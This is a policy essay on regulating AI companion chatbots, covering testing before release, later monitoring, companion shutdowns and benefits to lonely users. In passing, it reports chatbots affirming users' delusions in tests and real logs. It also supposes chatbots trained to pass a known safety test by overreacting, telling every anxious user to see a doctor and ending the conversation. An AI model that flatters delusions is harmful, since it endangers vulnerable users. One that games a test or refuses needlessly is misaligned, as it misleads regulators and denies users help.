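The argument for single-message rules is that they are easier to enforce than rules on gradual change. Correcting one message can also make later ones safer. When Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced a chatbot's first seriously concerning reply with a safer one, its next five replies were also safer, but only by about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale. It is hard to recognize which message to correct, because an early mistake, such as agreeing that a coincidence is meaningful, may look harmless without the rest of the conversation.

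### The case for testing before release

These results support testing chatbots in long conversations before releasing them to the public. A chatbot can answer a single crisis message correctly and still fail later in the conversation or after weeks of use. Weilnhammer and colleagues want developers and regulators to judge safety by the whole conversation, and Sterna and colleagues want tests that follow a model over time.

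Neither California nor Utah requires a test of how a companion affects adults over time. California comes closest among the states, but the risk assessment that Adam's Law will require before release doesn't have to include long conversations. Utah's incentive to test covers only mental health chatbots.

Cost is now a weaker objection to requiring audits, because Weilnhammer's team has made its testing software and data public. A small companion company could run a similar audit without designing its own. A regulator could require such an audit of every company and reserve expensive independent audits for the largest.

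A more serious problem is that companies could train their chatbots to pass a known test. A test that rewarded early warnings might produce chatbots that tell every anxious user to see a doctor and then end the conversation. Regulators could reduce this risk by regularly changing the simulated users and including healthy ones, so that a company also loses marks when its chatbot overreacts.

Testing before release also can't replace monitoring afterwards. The decline in questions that Chu and colleagues found took weeks to appear, and a company can change its model at any time. Moore and colleagues propose that companies share anonymized records of harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers and health authorities. Access would need tight controls, because an unusual life story can identify someone even after their name is removed. But without such records, researchers have to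 rely on the few people willing to share their own logs.

### When a companion changes or closes

Losing a companion can hurt even when the relationship was doing no obvious harm. In the UK trial, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot at the end of the month, and those who did reported more sadness about separation. Trial participants were about twice as likely to say goodbye as people in a parallel study who had used the chatbot only once, so politeness probably doesn't fully explain the choice.

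The reactions in the chat logs were more extreme. Some users worried constantly that a company would erase "their" chatbot, and wrote elaborate messages to carry its personality into new sessions. One believed a company had killed his AI girlfriend and talked about killing the company's staff. These users were already delusional, so most people who lose a companion won't react like this. Still, their behavior suggests an abrupt safety update can push attached users to look for ways around it.

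*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists vulnerability to a product's closure among the traits that could harm users. It also describes the opposite problem, that a relationship with a chatbot has no natural end, and quotes a Replika user who felt responsible for what would happen to the chatbot if the conversations stopped. The paper offers hypotheses, not measurements, but it identifies a difficulty for designers, because a companion is harmful if it makes leaving painful or if it disappears overnight.

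China requires operators to announce closures but sets no minimum notice period. The main US laws don't address users suddenly losing a companion or its features, and New York's feature bans may cause such losses on 1 January. Requiring 30 days' notice and a copy of the conversations, with an exception for urgent safety fixes, would cost operators little. It wouldn't force a failing company to keep running a product, and it would give users time to tell someone what they were about to lose.

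### What lonely users gain

Critics also argue that the laws ignore people who benefit from companions. Some young adults credited a companion with stopping their suicidal thoughts, and among Japanese adults the link between companion use and well-being was most positive for the loneliest. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 22,374 Reddit discussions about Character.AI and describes the app as a place where people try out social roles and express emotions. That could help someone who finds socializing difficult, but the study relies on public posts and doesn't measure whether users became less lonely.

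The UK trial gives less support for a lasting benefit. Warm chatbots improved people's mood right after a conversation by about 2.5 points more than cold ones, but the advantage shrank over the month. They made no detectable difference to depression, anxiety, loneliness or social connection. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics.

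Companions could still help lonely people despite this result. The study mainly compared warm chatbots with cold ones, so both groups had something to talk to, and an average across the whole population could miss a gain among its loneliest members. Therabot's trial found improvements, but its makers designed it as a treatment and supervised its use. A fair test would recruit lonely people, give some a companion and others an equally absorbing activity, and follow both groups for longer than a month.

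Most duties that cover adult users, such as notices and crisis referrals, still let them use the chatbot for companionship. Minors are at greater risk of losing a benefit, especially under New York's limits on chatbot memory.

Ambrose makes the broadest case for narrower rules, arguing that legislators are copying social media policies that cut children off from useful technology without addressing its particular risks. Ambrose favors better parental controls, digital literacy, clear standards for AI that offers licensed professional services, and rules for conversations in which a child mentions suicide. Ambrose opposes time limits, content restrictions, bans for minors and what Ambrose calls scapegoating sycophancy, but praises part of the CHATBOT Act, a federal bill from Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, for letting parents themselves set time limits and switch off rewards and notifications.

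The evidence partly supports Ambrose. Sycophancy does the most damage to users with a particular vulnerability, so a general ban on flattery will change many harmless conversations to reach a few dangerous ones. Also, nobody has shown that a two-hour limit makes children healthier. But calling sycophancy a scapegoat goes too far, because chatbots have repeatedly affirmed delusions in both tests and real logs. A narrower rule could require a chatbot to stop affirming a belief once the user shows signs of losing touch with reality. *AI Psychosis* (2026) found that adjusting replies to signs of delusion in the user's messages substantially weakened the escalation.

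Ambrose's paper is about children, so it proposes nothing for a 30-year-old who lives alone and has begun to believe that a chatbot is sending secret messages. The state companion laws also offer that person little beyond crisis protocols.
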